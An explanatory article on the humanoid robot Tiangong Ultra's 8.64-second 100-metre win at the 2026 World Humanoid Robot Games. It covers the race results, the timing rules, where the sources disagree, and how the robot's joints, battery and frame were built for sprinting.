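# Tiangong Ultra's 8.64-second 100 metres at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games

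## The Games, the company and the robot

On 26 August 2026 Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid robot from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won the 100 metres at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in 8.64 seconds. The human world record, which Usain Bolt set in Berlin in 2009, is 9.58 seconds.

A humanoid robot has a torso, two legs and usually two arms, in roughly human proportions. Tiangong Ultra had also won the 100 metres at the first Games, in August 2025, but its time was 21.50 seconds, which most healthy young adults could beat. The winning time fell by about 60 per cent in a year.

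### The Games

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Beijing to host second World Humanoid Robot Games in August*, list four organisers: the Beijing municipal government, the state broadcaster China Media Group, the World Robot Cooperation Organization and the RoboCup Asia-Pacific Confederation, part of a long-running robot football movement. The first edition, in 2025, drew 280 teams and just over 500 robots to 26 events. The second ran from 22 to 26 August 2026 at the National Speed Skating Oval, a Beijing venue from the 2022 Winter Olympics. According to the official preview, Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), 666 teams entered 2,056 robots for 1,301 sessions across 51 events. Thirty of the events were sports, from sprinting and football to weightlifting and free fighting. The other 21, up from six in 2025, were scenario contests, which simulate a job such as hotel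 service, housework or firefighting.

Entrants came from 16 countries, but nearly all were from China. According to ThePrint's *China raises the bar for 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), 641 teams and 1,975 robots were Chinese, which leaves 25 teams and 81 robots for the other 15 countries.

The 2025 entry rules, set out in Beijing Municipal Government's *Official Registration Now Open for 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games*, required a robot to have a torso, upper limbs, two legs and an onboard energy source. The distance from its centre of gravity to the soles of its feet, at full stretch, had to be 40 to 70 per cent of its height. Officials at the 2026 Games inspected each runner before its race, according to *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026) in the daily 新京报 (Beijing News). They measured its height, checked for rubber soles (spikes were against the rules) and allowed no more than two human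 operators per robot.

The races had two size groups based on height, each with its own final. Tiangong Ultra, at 1.8 metres, ran in the large group. X-Humanoid's smaller humanoid, Tiangong Omni, ran in the small group. The state broadcaster's finance desk, 央视财经, reports in *百米、跳高，这些项目的世界纪录都被机器人打破了* (2026) that Omni is under 1.4 metres tall. The small-group winner ran the 100 metres in 11.98 seconds, so only the large-group winner beat Bolt's time.

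For 2026 the organisers also cut the time limit for the 100 metres from three minutes to one. The 2025 limit allowed a robot to average as little as 0.56 metres per second, well below walking pace.

The other big rule change concerned autonomy, meaning that a robot operates without a person steering or commanding it during the task. According to 新京报's *解码机器人赛跑* (2026), all track races except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races had to be autonomous once the robots were moving. The requirement therefore applied to the flat 100 metres, although the official English preview's exception for "the 100m and 400m hurdle races" can easily be misread as exempting it. An operator still started the robot by listening for the gun and then sending the command to run, so a false start was the operator's mistake.

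Accounts disagree on whether the robots in the 2025 sprint ran autonomously. The rules that year allowed either remote control or autonomy. Peng (2025) wrote in *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says* that the robots needed a person with a controller to send forward, backward, left and right commands, whereas ThePrint reported that Tiangong Ultra ran autonomously. ThePrint is probably right about this robot. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at X-Humanoid, told 新京报 that the company's robots kept to their lanes in 2025 by visually following the painted lines, a method that needs no one to steer. By 2026 they located themselves on a stored map of the hall instead. But Chen Bin, who managed the athletics events, remembered operators following the 2025 runners with remote controls, so Peng's description may well fit many of the other robots.

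### X-Humanoid and its many names

X-Humanoid was founded in November 2023. It is based in Yizhuang, a development zone in southeast Beijing that was long home to carmakers and is now one of China's main robotics clusters. Eduardo Baptista, who visited for Reuters in September 2026, describes a mix of state-owned and private investors, including the robot maker UBTech and the technology companies Xiaomi and Baidu. New Atlas' 2024 article *China's home-grown general-purpose humanoid jogs out at 6 km/h* lists the partners as UBTech, Xiaomi, Beijing Yizhuang Investment Holdings and Beijing Jingcheng Machinery Electric. It does not include Baidu, which presumably joined later.

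The company is partly a public institution and partly a business. It began as China's first "provincial-level" humanoid robot innovation centre, according to the official description quoted by New Atlas, and the Chinese press now describes it as a national one. It develops hardware, motion-control software and AI for the wider industry, and also sells its own robots. This double role was visible at the Games. Wang Haihua, a deputy general manager, said in an interview with the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), *“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026), that X-Humanoid and more than 30 universities, research institutes and industry partners had together organised over 60 teams with nearly 200 robots. That is close to a tenth of all the robots in the competition.

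Results lists can be hard to read because Tiangong robots competed under several team names. At least three of those teams, Tianjiao, Tianxiao and Tianzhuo, belonged to X-Humanoid. *北京人形包揽机器人运动会百米决赛冠亚军* (高, 2026) reports that Tianjiao and Tianxiao finished first and second in the large-group 100 metres, and that Tianxiao and Tianzhuo did the same in the small group. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) credits the 8.64 seconds to "Tianjiao Team" without naming the model, which was Tiangong Ultra.

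English sources also vary in how they name the company and the robot. The city government's releases translate X-Humanoid's formal Chinese name as "Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics", while Reuters uses "Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre". The robot's name appears as Tiangong Ultra, Tien Kung Ultra and TienKung Ultra, and Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) uses two of these spellings on the same page.

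The engineer behind the robot also appears to go by two names. Baptista interviewed "Jack Guo", 34, who leads the development of Ultra and Omni. Two and a half weeks earlier, 新京报 had quoted Guo Yijie, of the company's humanoid department, as the head of Ultra's development. Neither report gives both names, but the surname, employer and job match.

### From a jog to a sprint

The first Tiangong appeared in 2024. It stood 1.63 metres tall, weighed 43 kilograms and jogged at a steady 6 kilometres per hour. It could handle slopes and stairs without its 3D vision sensors. X-Humanoid described it as the first full-sized humanoid able to run on electric drive alone. New Atlas doubted this because Unitree's H1 and Boston Dynamics' electric Atlas already existed.

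That first model had three degrees of freedom in each arm and six in each leg. A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a joint can move. A knee that only bends and straightens has one, while a hip that also swings sideways and rotates has three. An actuator, the unit of motor, gears and electronics at a joint, produces the movement. A control policy, a trained program that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second, controls the actuators. News reports usually call this policy a running program or a running strategy. X-Humanoid told Peng that even when the robot stands still, the leg motors must keep supplying torque, or turning force, against gravity, while the control system constantly adjusts the force at each joint to keep the robot upright.

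Tiangong Ultra is the large running model in the family. Guo told Baptista that it began as an experiment in how far humanoid movement could go and was not originally designed to win a race. *38.15秒跑完400米，天工队夺得本届人形机器人运动会首金* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Ultra as 1.8 metres tall and 52 kilograms, but Baptista gives its weight as 75 kilograms. Baptista's figure is probably closer to the weight of the machine that raced in 2026, because it comes from a visit to the workshop after the Games, while the lower one seems to come from a general product description.

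Ultra's first big win was the first Beijing E-Town half marathon for humanoids in April 2025, which it ran in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Only six of the 20 teams finished. Ultra's average speed of 7.9 kilometres per hour was not much faster than the first Tiangong's jog, but it kept this up for 21 kilometres. Four months later, it ran the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds at the first Games.

The best 100-metre time at the 2025 Games was 21.50 seconds, which Peng, writing in October 2025, called the best by any humanoid. ThePrint, IT之家 and 新京报 give the same time, and Beijing Daily's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) rounds it to 21.5. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) mistakenly gives it as "over 12 seconds", which would reduce the year's improvement from about 60 per cent to under 30.

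The table below lists the main marks set before August 2026, with the 8.64-second run at the end for comparison. Speeds are averages over the whole distance unless the table gives a peak.

| Date | Robot | Mark | Speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A two-legged robot from the United States | 100 m in 24.73 s | 4.0 |
| 2024 | First Tiangong | Steady jog | 1.7 |
| April 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | Half marathon in 2:40:42 | 2.2 |
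| August 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m in 21.50 s | 4.7 |
| February 2026 | MirrorMe's Bolt | Treadmill run | about 10 (peak) |
| April 2026 | Unitree humanoid | Company claim | about 10 (peak) |
| April 2026 | Honor's Lightning | Half marathon in 50:26 | 7.0 |
| August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m in 8.64 s | 11.6 |

The two peak speeds from early 2026 are weaker evidence than the race times. MirrorMe, a Chinese robotics firm, developed its robot with a humanoid institute at Zhejiang University and named it after the sprinter. The robot is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms, and in a video it outlasted the firm's founder, Wang Hongtao, on a treadmill. The state broadcaster CGTN calculated that at its top speed the robot could in theory run 100 metres in 10 seconds. That assumes the robot crosses the start line at full speed. From a standstill it would take longer, and it would also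 have to stay in its lane, which a treadmill does not test. Unitree, the Hangzhou company behind the H1, claimed a similar speed in April.

Lightning's half-marathon result is much better established. Honor, a Shenzhen company best known for its phones, won the second E-Town race with the robot on 19 April 2026 in 50:26, compared with a human world record of 57:20. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) calls the robot "Flash", a different translation of its name. The robot navigated autonomously. Teams could use remote control, but the organisers multiplied their times by 1.2. About 40 per cent of the more than 100 teams ran autonomously.

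Lightning finished more than three times faster than Tiangong Ultra had the year before. Its average speed over 21 kilometres was about 50 per cent higher than Ultra's over 100 metres in August 2025. The 21.50-second record was therefore badly out of date by the spring of 2026, and the August result looks so sudden partly because the Games take place only once a year. Some people in the industry had expected it. In October 2025 Wang Chuang, who heads a business line at the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, told Peng that robots would outrun Bolt at the next Games, because performance can climb quickly once manufacturers tune a machine for a single task such as running. By the time the Games opened, Honor had also prepared Lightning for the sprints, and it became Tiangong Ultra's closest rival.

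## The three races, from 9.39 to 8.64 seconds

Lightning had already beaten Bolt's time in practice when the Games opened. Honor said the robot ran 100 metres in 9.32 seconds in a trial, with a peak speed of 14.5 metres per second, according to *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026). *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (Majumdar, 2026) reports that Honor had lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres since the April half marathon, to 1.05 metres. That headline refers to the practice run, not a race. Tiangong Ultra later ran the same time in a heat, so 9.32 seconds can refer to either robot.

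| Date in 2026 | Run | Tiangong Ultra | Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the opening | Honor's practice run | – | 9.32 s |
| 22 August | Heat at the opening ceremony | 9.39 s | 9.47 s |
| By 23 August | Later heats | 9.34 s and 9.32 s | – |
| 25 August | Semifinal | 8.86 s | 8.94 s |
| 26 August | Final | 8.64 s | Probably third |

### The opening heat

The organisers staged one of the heats during the opening ceremony on 22 August. Lightning led early, but Tiangong Ultra overtook it near the finish and won by 0.08 seconds, according to Baptista, Wang and Diviggiano in a Reuters report from 25 August. At their speed by then, that is a little over a metre. A Unitree robot came third in 12.41 seconds, according to Humanoid Guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint*. It averaged 8.1 metres per second, well below the peak of about 10 that Unitree had claimed in April.

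Tiangong Ultra won despite a very poor start. *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by AsiaOne, reports that the robot stood still for almost a full second after the signal and suggests that the signal did not register. It is unclear whether the delay came from the operator who sent the start command, the transmission or the robot's software. Han Gang of X-Humanoid told 新京报 that a robot needs some time to start moving even after it receives the command, and that the company used training to shorten this delay.

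The robot was also slow to accelerate once it moved. After the heat, Guo said Tiangong Ultra started and accelerated more slowly than Lightning but had a higher top speed, which let it catch up in the second half of the race. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) used his explanation to predict how the final might go. Guo later told Baptista that the robot's heavier legs limited its early acceleration. Once it passed about 10 metres per second, it could keep gaining speed and catch its rivals.

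新京报 reports that Tiangong Ultra ran 9.34 and 9.32 seconds in later heats, again after mistakes at the start. Its fastest race time before the semifinal was therefore 9.32 seconds, but most English-language coverage omits these heats and compares the semifinal time with 9.39 seconds.

Several machines probably ran these times. Global Times attributes the three heat times to Tiangong robots from different teams, and Beijing Daily names Tianzhuo as the team that ran 9.39 seconds at the opening ceremony. Tianjiao won the final. The state broadcaster's *8秒64！机器人再破百米纪录* (王, 朱 and 刘, 2026) instead credits Tianjiao with the opening run, the semifinal and the final. Beijing Daily's account fits better with the separate heat times. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) credits all three marks to the same robot model, which is the safest description. The same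 X-Humanoid engineers were developing the model throughout.

### Between the heat and the semifinal

X-Humanoid brought three control policies for sprinting to the Games, all trained in simulation. One was already proven in use, while the other two were expected to be faster but had been tested less. Baptista reports that Tiangong Ultra used a different policy in each of the three races, but doesn't say which it used when. The team may well have chosen the proven one for the opening ceremony, where a fall would have been embarrassing.

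Between races, the engineers went back to their test site, pushed the faster policies harder and adjusted the navigation and running controls. They worked through several nights and sometimes tested into the next day before returning to the venue. Robots stumbled and crashed during this work, so the team used backups while repair crews fixed the damaged ones.

Spare robots only partly helped, because robots of the same model behaved differently. A setting that worked on one could presumably cause trouble on another, since small differences in motors and joints matter more at high speed. The team therefore had to get a policy working on the particular robot that would race, which might have just been repaired.

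Tiangong Ultra ran 8.86 seconds in its semifinal on 25 August. Honor's Lightning ran 8.94 seconds in the same round. The two were probably in the same race, since an AsiaOne photograph shows Tiangong Ultra crossing the line next to Honor robots. According to Baptista and colleagues, a robot broke apart while running in the other semifinal.

王 and colleagues give the time as 8.85 seconds, but Reuters, AP and Global Times all give 8.86. The round between the heats and the final was called the *fusai* (复赛) in Chinese, which Reuters translates as "semifinal" and Global Times as "repechage". "Semifinal" is the better translation, because a repechage gives losing competitors a second chance to qualify and Tiangong Ultra had won its heat.

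### The final

On the morning of 26 August the team was still testing a newly trained policy. Baptista reports that it worked repeatedly in trials but failed on the competition track. The engineers presumably went back to one of the policies they had brought to the Games. Guo was uneasy before the race and said he relaxed only when the robot had started smoothly and passed 50 metres.

Five robots ran in the large-group final. 新华网's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026), a set of captioned photographs from Xinhua's Chinese website, names their teams as Feileishen, Tianxiao, Tianjiao, Jinghong Dongli and Fenghuo Shandian. Tianjiao's Tiangong Ultra again gained on its rivals late in the race, overtook more decisively than in the opening heat, and won in 8.64 seconds.

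X-Humanoid's Tianxiao team took silver and Fenghuo Shandian took bronze, according to 高, who gives no times for either. The bronze team was probably running Honor's Lightning, since the robot's Chinese name is *Shandian* (闪电, "lightning") and Global Times reports that it had reached the final.

Xinhua's English post *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) credits both gold and silver to Team Tianjiao. This looks like a mistake, because Xinhua's Chinese captions show Tianjiao and Tianxiao as separate teams with one robot each. The 2025 rules also limited each team to one robot per event, so a single team could not have won both medals if that limit still applied.

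AP first reported the winning time as 8.84 seconds and later corrected it to 8.64, according to Humanoid Guide's *Tiangong Ultra lowers 100 meter record again to 8.64 seconds*. The wrong figure had already spread, and Bleacher Report (2026) repeated it. A time of 8.84 seconds would make the final only 0.02 seconds faster than the semifinal. Jiang and Baptista, who covered the final for Reuters, give 8.64 seconds, as do the Beijing city government and Xinhua.

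### Where the time came from

Tiangong Ultra's time fell by 0.75 seconds between the opening heat and the final. It ran 0.53 seconds faster in the semifinal than in the heat, and another 0.22 seconds faster in the final.

Most of the first gain seems to have come from the start. Guo estimated that by the semifinal the team had cut roughly half a second from the robot's starting response. Subtracting the wait from each race time gives a rough idea of how long the robot was actually moving:

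- In the opening heat it stood for almost a second and finished in 9.39 seconds, so it was moving for about 8.4 seconds.
- In the semifinal the wait was about half a second and the time was 8.86 seconds, which again leaves about 8.4 seconds of movement.

By these figures, the robot ran hardly any faster in the semifinal than it had three days earlier. With the same start as in the semifinal, it would have finished the opening run in about 8.9 seconds.

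This calculation is approximate. "Almost a full second" comes from race video, and "roughly half a second" from an engineer's estimate after the event. If either is off by a tenth of a second, the new policy could have made a real difference. The semifinal was 0.46 seconds faster than the fastest heat, 9.32 seconds, and a better start could account for all of that gain.

Lightning's results are another reason for caution, because it also improved by 0.53 seconds between the opening heat and the semifinal, from 9.47 to 8.94. Honor may have fixed a slow start of its own, or made Lightning run faster after the start. Both teams may also have run conservatively at the opening ceremony. Lightning's practice time of 9.32 seconds suggests that it could have run faster that night.

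The last 0.22 seconds are harder to divide between a shorter wait at the start and faster running. After the semifinal the team shifted its focus from the start to speed, but Guo credited the win in the final to both a faster reaction and late acceleration. If the robot still waited half a second, it was moving for only about 8.1 seconds, a clear increase in speed. If the team had cut the wait to 0.3 seconds, it was moving for about 8.3 seconds, a much smaller increase. In either case, at least two-thirds or so of the total improvement during the Games came from the shorter wait.

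### How the races were timed

*2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), the organising committee's rule book for the first Games, adapts the Chinese Athletics Association's rules for human runners. Robots start from a standing position and may leave only after the gun. A robot that lifts a foot between "on your marks" and the gun receives a yellow card and a two-second penalty. A robot finishes when any part of its torso reaches the finish line. The head, neck and limbs do not count, so a robot cannot gain time by stretching out an arm.

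The rulebook also sets a five-second penalty for each time a robot leaves its lane and interferes with another. If a robot falls, its operators may stand it back up with the referee's permission, but the clock keeps running.

Some of these rules still applied in 2026, since Tiangong Omni's winning time in the small-group 400 metres included a penalty, according to 新京报. The 2025 layout had four racing lanes with empty lanes between them, but five robots ran in the 2026 final. The 8.64 seconds almost certainly includes no penalty, because even the two-second penalty would mean the robot had finished in 6.64 seconds.

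More importantly, last year's winning time was adjusted. In 2025 the organisers multiplied the times of fully autonomous robots by 0.8 and left those of remote-controlled robots unchanged. People's Daily's *人形机器人，更快更高更强* (2025) reports that two Unitree H1 robots and two Tiangong Ultras ran in that year's 100-metre final. An H1 crossed the line first, but a Tiangong Ultra won because it had run autonomously, which reduced its official time to 21.50 seconds.

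Dividing 21.50 by 0.8 gives Tiangong Ultra an actual time of about 26.9 seconds, or an average speed of 3.7 metres per second rather than 4.7. That was slower than the American two-legged robot's 24.73 seconds in 2022. Leaving penalties aside, the H1 must have taken more than 21.50 seconds, or it would have won, and less than 26.9, because it finished ahead of Tiangong Ultra. The 21.50 seconds usually given as the 2025 record is therefore an adjusted score, and no robot in the final ran that time.

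新京报 reports that the organisers dropped the factor for running events in 2026 because all the runners had to be autonomous. The 8.64 seconds is therefore an actual time, and the fair comparison is with the 2025 winner's actual time of 26.9 seconds. On that basis, the winning time fell by about 68 per cent in a year, compared with 60 per cent on the official figures.

Officials also looked for hidden remote control. While a 新京报 reporter was filming from inside the track, a competition staff member checked whether the reporter's device had its wireless hotspot on.

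### What kind of record it is

The 8.64 seconds is a record for the World Humanoid Robot Games, according to Xinhua and Global Times. The Games had taken place only once before, so the previous record was the adjusted 21.50 seconds from 2025. The large-group Unitree robot that came third in the opening heat in 2026 also beat that time.

新京报 calls the result a "world record" for robots in the 100 metres. This is reasonable if it means the fastest time a humanoid had run in public, since even Lightning's best practice time was 0.68 seconds slower. The term does not mean that an athletics body had ratified the result.

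The time doesn't count in human athletics, where Bolt's 9.58 seconds remains the world record. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out that the robots competed in their own categories and under their own conditions. After the opening heat, Humanoid Guide also warned against a like-for-like comparison without fuller information about the timing, the start procedure and how the teams operated their robots. Later reports on the start command and the autonomy rule supplied some of that information. The published times included the slow starts, so Tiangong Ultra beat Bolt's mark on 22 August despite standing still for nearly a second at the start.

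## How the robot's body was built for sprinting

X-Humanoid rebuilt much of Tiangong Ultra between the 2025 and 2026 Games but kept the name. Beihang University, whose students adapted one of the robots for a race, calls the newer version "Tiangong ULTRA 2026". Shortly before the April 2025 half marathon, the older version could run at 12 kilometres per hour, or 3.3 metres per second, according to 环球网's *轻量化设计+运动算法迭代 “天工Ultra”全力备战半马*. Baptista reports that the 2026 robot can exceed 17 metres per second, about five times as fast.

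The new robot is also about 20 kilograms heavier than the older version. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) gives the older version's weight as about 55 kilograms, and Baptista gives the new one's as 75. X-Humanoid's engineers talk mostly about making the robot lighter, so the extra weight probably comes from larger motors and the battery that supplies them.

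### The published specifications

Few figures are available for the 2026 sprinter beyond its mass and a height of about 1.8 metres. After the opening heat, Humanoid Guide noted that reports gave no dimensions, power figures or exact configuration. X-Humanoid's engineers also gave no leg length, joint count or motor ratings in their later interviews.

Two related robots give a sense of scale. Walker Tienkung is a commercial running robot that UBTech, an investor in X-Humanoid, developed with the company. UBTech's *Product Overview* lists the torque and speed of every joint. Humanoid Guide's *Welcome, Tien Kung 3.0 Humanoid Robot!* describes Tiangong 3.0, X-Humanoid's own general-purpose humanoid. The table gives torque in newton metres (N·m). One newton metre is the turning force of a one-newton push at the end of a one-metre lever.

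| Robot | Height | Mass | Degrees of freedom | Highest joint torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, April 2025 | about 1.8 m | about 55 kg | – | – |
| Tiangong Ultra, August 2026 | about 1.8 m | 75 kg | – | – |
| Walker Tienkung | – | – | up to 42 | 300 N·m |
| Tiangong 3.0 | 1.69 m | 62 kg | 43 | 400 N·m |

None of the figures in the last two rows applies to the sprinter, whose joints are almost certainly stronger or faster than Walker Tienkung's.

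### Joints that are both strong and fast

Guo considers the joints the key upgrade since 2025. He said in 新京报's *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026) that their torque and rotation speed had risen sharply and that the motors were more powerful. Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, told 新京报 on the day of the closing ceremony that the company designs all of Ultra's and Omni's joints itself and had worked extensively on their torque and rotation speed.

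A sprinter needs torque to push off and joints that turn fast enough for its running speed. While a foot is on the track, the hip passes over it at the robot's running speed, so if the leg is straight, the hip joint has to turn at that speed divided by the leg length. A robot with one-metre legs running at 17 metres per second would need 17 radians per second, or about 162 revolutions per minute (rpm).

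Walker Tienkung's hip and knee joints reach at most 125 rpm. By the same calculation, a one-metre leg with those hips would reach at most about 13 metres per second. The knee and ankle can add some speed, so this isn't a hard limit, but the robot would struggle well before that point because an electric motor produces less torque as it approaches its top speed. The spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's, which leaves less voltage to drive the current that produces torque.

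Gears alone cannot give a joint both more torque and more speed. Electric motors tend to spin fast but produce little torque, so most robots have gears between the motor and the joint, which multiply the torque and divide the speed by the same ratio. With 10:1 gears, a hypothetical motor that produces up to 20 N·m and spins at up to 3,000 rpm would give the joint up to 200 N·m and 300 rpm. With 20:1 gears, the joint would get up to 400 N·m but only 150 rpm. Friction aside, the maximum power is the same in both cases, because power is torque multiplied by rotation speed. To raise both torque and speed, the engineers needed more powerful motors, which fits Guo's description.

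A high gear ratio also makes a leg harder to swing back and forth. Each time the leg changes direction, the spinning part of the motor has to reverse too. Its resistance at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio, so doubling the ratio from 10:1 to 20:1 quadruples it.

This trade-off may help explain why Tiangong Ultra started slowly and finished fast. A robot geared for speed would have less torque at the start, but could keep accelerating after its rivals' joints reached their limits. Guo attributed the slow acceleration to heavy legs, and both explanations could be true. Lightning, which led early in the opening heat, had very strong joints. Liang Hongjun, a Beijing industry official, said in the China Securities Journal's *人形机器人半程马拉松深度复盘* (2026) that Lightning's motors peaked at 600 N·m in April, compared with about 420 N·m for the strongest robot in the previous year's half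 marathon.

### A battery for a nine-second race

Tang also credited a battery that can release a very large current at once. According to UBTech's figures, Walker Tienkung's hip and knee motors produce 2 N·m at the joint for each ampere, so one motor needs 150 amperes to reach its peak of 300 N·m. The current from the battery can be lower, because the motor's electronics can convert a smaller current at a higher voltage into a larger one at a lower voltage, but the battery has to power several joints at the same time.

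For example, if two hips and two knees each delivered 150 N·m while turning at 10 radians per second, each joint would produce 1.5 kilowatts, for a total of 6 kilowatts. A 50-volt battery would have to supply 120 amperes, even with no losses. But nine seconds at that power would use only about 15 watt-hours, roughly what a phone battery holds. A sprinting robot could therefore use a fairly small battery, as long as it can discharge very quickly. Walker Tienkung's batteries, by contrast, last more than three and a half hours.

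The short race also makes heat less of a problem. The heat from a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, so a motor can produce its peak torque only briefly. Walker Tienkung's waist joint, for example, can sustain 35 N·m but peaks at 91. Han Gang said in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that engineers had to pay closer attention to cooling the hip joints in a half marathon. Honor used liquid cooling for that race, according to 环球时报, the Chinese edition of Global Times. Over 100 metres, a team can run the motors much closer to their peak. Guo also said that X-Humanoid had made the robot's electrical parts more reliable, which would have helped them handle these brief, heavy loads.

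### Moving the weight up the legs

Tang said the engineers had moved the heavier joints upwards to make the lower legs lighter. This can help the robot sprint even if its total weight stays the same.

A running leg swings back and forth about the hip. Its moment of inertia is its resistance to changes in that swing. Each small part of the leg contributes its mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the hip, so doubling a part's distance from the hip quadruples its contribution.

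A 2-kilogram motor near the ankle, 0.8 metres below the hip, would add 2 × 0.8², or 1.28 kg m², to the leg's moment of inertia about the hip. Moving it up to around the knee, 0.4 metres below the hip, would reduce this to 2 × 0.4², or 0.32 kg m². These figures are illustrative and do not come from X-Humanoid.

The saving is large compared with the torque a hip motor can produce. If the leg goes from swinging backwards at 10 radians per second to swinging forwards at the same speed in a tenth of a second, it accelerates at 200 radians per second squared. The hip then needs 256 N·m to reverse the swing of the low-mounted motor alone, but only 64 N·m for the higher one. Walker Tienkung's hip peaks at 300 N·m, so the low-mounted motor would use most of that torque.

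Engineers can use a rod or belt to drive an ankle from a motor higher up, fit a weaker ankle motor, or remove one of the ankle's joints. Tang did not say which of these X-Humanoid chose. Walker Tienkung's ankles have a peak torque of only 36 N·m, about an eighth of that of its hips and knees, so this family of robots already had most of its strength near the top of the leg.

Guo described the robot's legs as heavy compared with its rivals', while Tang said the engineers had made the lower legs lighter. Both can be true, because powerful hip and knee motors can make a leg heavy overall even if there is little weight near the foot.

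### A lighter frame

X-Humanoid also redesigned parts of the torso and waist. According to Guo's account in AsiaOne, this cut weight and reduced the effort of moving the body during a run. A lighter torso needs less force to accelerate and puts less load on the legs at each landing. The waist also has to counter twisting in a sprint, because a leg that swings forward tends to turn the body the other way. Guo said the robot's range of movement had improved, but did not say in which joints.

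Tang named aluminium-magnesium alloy among the frame's materials. Both metals are much less dense than steel but bend more easily. Engineers can compensate by making parts thicker or wider, which makes them much stiffer and can still leave them lighter than steel ones.

X-Humanoid was already working on this trade-off in 2025. Wei Jiaxing, who handles the company's publicity, told the state broadcaster in the 环球网 report that the team was trying to balance weight and stiffness, because extra weight makes a robot less agile and too little stiffness makes it less stable. If a leg flexes when it lands, the foot is not quite where the joint sensors indicate, and the control policy has to correct for the difference.

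Strength was also a problem. "Legs broke, waists broke," Guo told Baptista about the earlier stages of development. He did not say whether those parts were too light or the robot had fallen too often.

### Motors instead of muscles

The motors also affect how the robot runs. A muscle can only pull, so a human joint needs one muscle to bend it and another to straighten it. The tendons that connect these muscles to bone store energy as they stretch at each landing, and return some of it when the runner pushes off. Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid laboratory at the South Korean university KAIST, told AsiaOne that an electric motor "simply creates rotation" and that engineers can attach it directly at the joint.

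A motor can drive a joint in either direction and reverse it quickly, but it cannot store energy as a tendon does unless engineers add a spring. For the 2025 half marathon, the team put the older Tiangong Ultra in ordinary human running shoes to absorb some of the shock.

A robot like Tiangong Ultra gains more from moving its legs quickly than from a long, springy stride, so it takes shorter, faster steps than a human sprinter. Park Suhan, a robotics professor at Kwangwoon University in Seoul, thought the robot's gait reflected what its motors did best rather than an attempt to copy human sprinting.

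### Longer legs for Lightning

Lightning had 0.95-metre legs at the April half marathon. Honor modelled the design on elite human athletes, according to 环球时报. The legs were extended to 1.05 metres before the Games, which The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt’s 100m record* calls "a design change aimed at one number".

Longer legs let a robot run faster without faster hip joints. At the same rotation speed, a 1.05-metre leg covers about 11 per cent more ground than a 0.95-metre one. The longer leg also increases the moment of inertia of any mass at the foot by about 22 per cent, making it harder to swing. Strong motors like Lightning's make this less of a problem.

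Unitree's new humanoid, nicknamed "Superman", has 0.85-metre legs and reached 12.66 metres per second in a company video, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026). With straight legs, its hips would have to turn at about 142 rpm to reach that speed. Lightning has longer legs, so its hips would need to turn at only about 132 rpm to reach the 14.5 metres per second that Honor reported from its practice run.

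Leg length did not decide the title, though. Tiangong Ultra beat Lightning in the opening heat and the semifinal, and its top speed of more than 17 metres per second is well above the speed Lightning reached in practice. Without knowing Ultra's leg length, we cannot tell how much of that advantage came from faster joints.

### What the sprinters did without

Some of the weight savings came from leaving parts out. Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the record-breaking robots had fewer degrees of freedom in their shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles, and no wrists or hands. He said this reduced their mass and let engineers move more of the remaining mass higher up the limbs.

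Hands and wrists make up a large share of the joints in a full-featured humanoid. They account for 18 of the 42 degrees of freedom in the best-equipped version of Walker Tienkung. Tiangong 3.0 has 12 of its 43 in the hands alone, according to Humanoid Guide's *Tien Kung 3.0*. The weight of these joints at the ends of the arms makes the arms harder to swing. Han told Global Times that fast arm swings could overheat the smaller Omni's shoulder joints and use more energy, so a sprinter benefits from light arms.

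Walter did not say which hip and ankle joints were missing. Each of Walker Tienkung's legs has three degrees of freedom at the hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle. Running straight ahead depends mainly on the joints that swing the leg forwards and backwards. The others help the robot turn or keep its balance sideways, so removing them saves weight but makes the robot less versatile.

Tang's description probably fits the 100-metre robots but not every Tiangong Ultra at the Games. He said the winners could not have run the 4 × 100-metre relay because they had no hands for the handover, but a photograph in the same Live Science article shows a Tiangong Ultra team in the relay final. He also said that X-Humanoid's robots could hold more than 10 metres per second through a bend by leaning like a motorcycle.

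The Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网, using material from UBTech, also describes a Tiangong Ultra that could grasp things. Its article *百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录* (2026) says the robot won a five-part contest that included carrying a heavy load, passing an object and picking up a target. Before the contest, 新京报 had reported that Tiangong 3.0 would compete. X-Humanoid may have switched robots or fitted an Ultra with hands or grippers, or UBTech may have named the wrong model.

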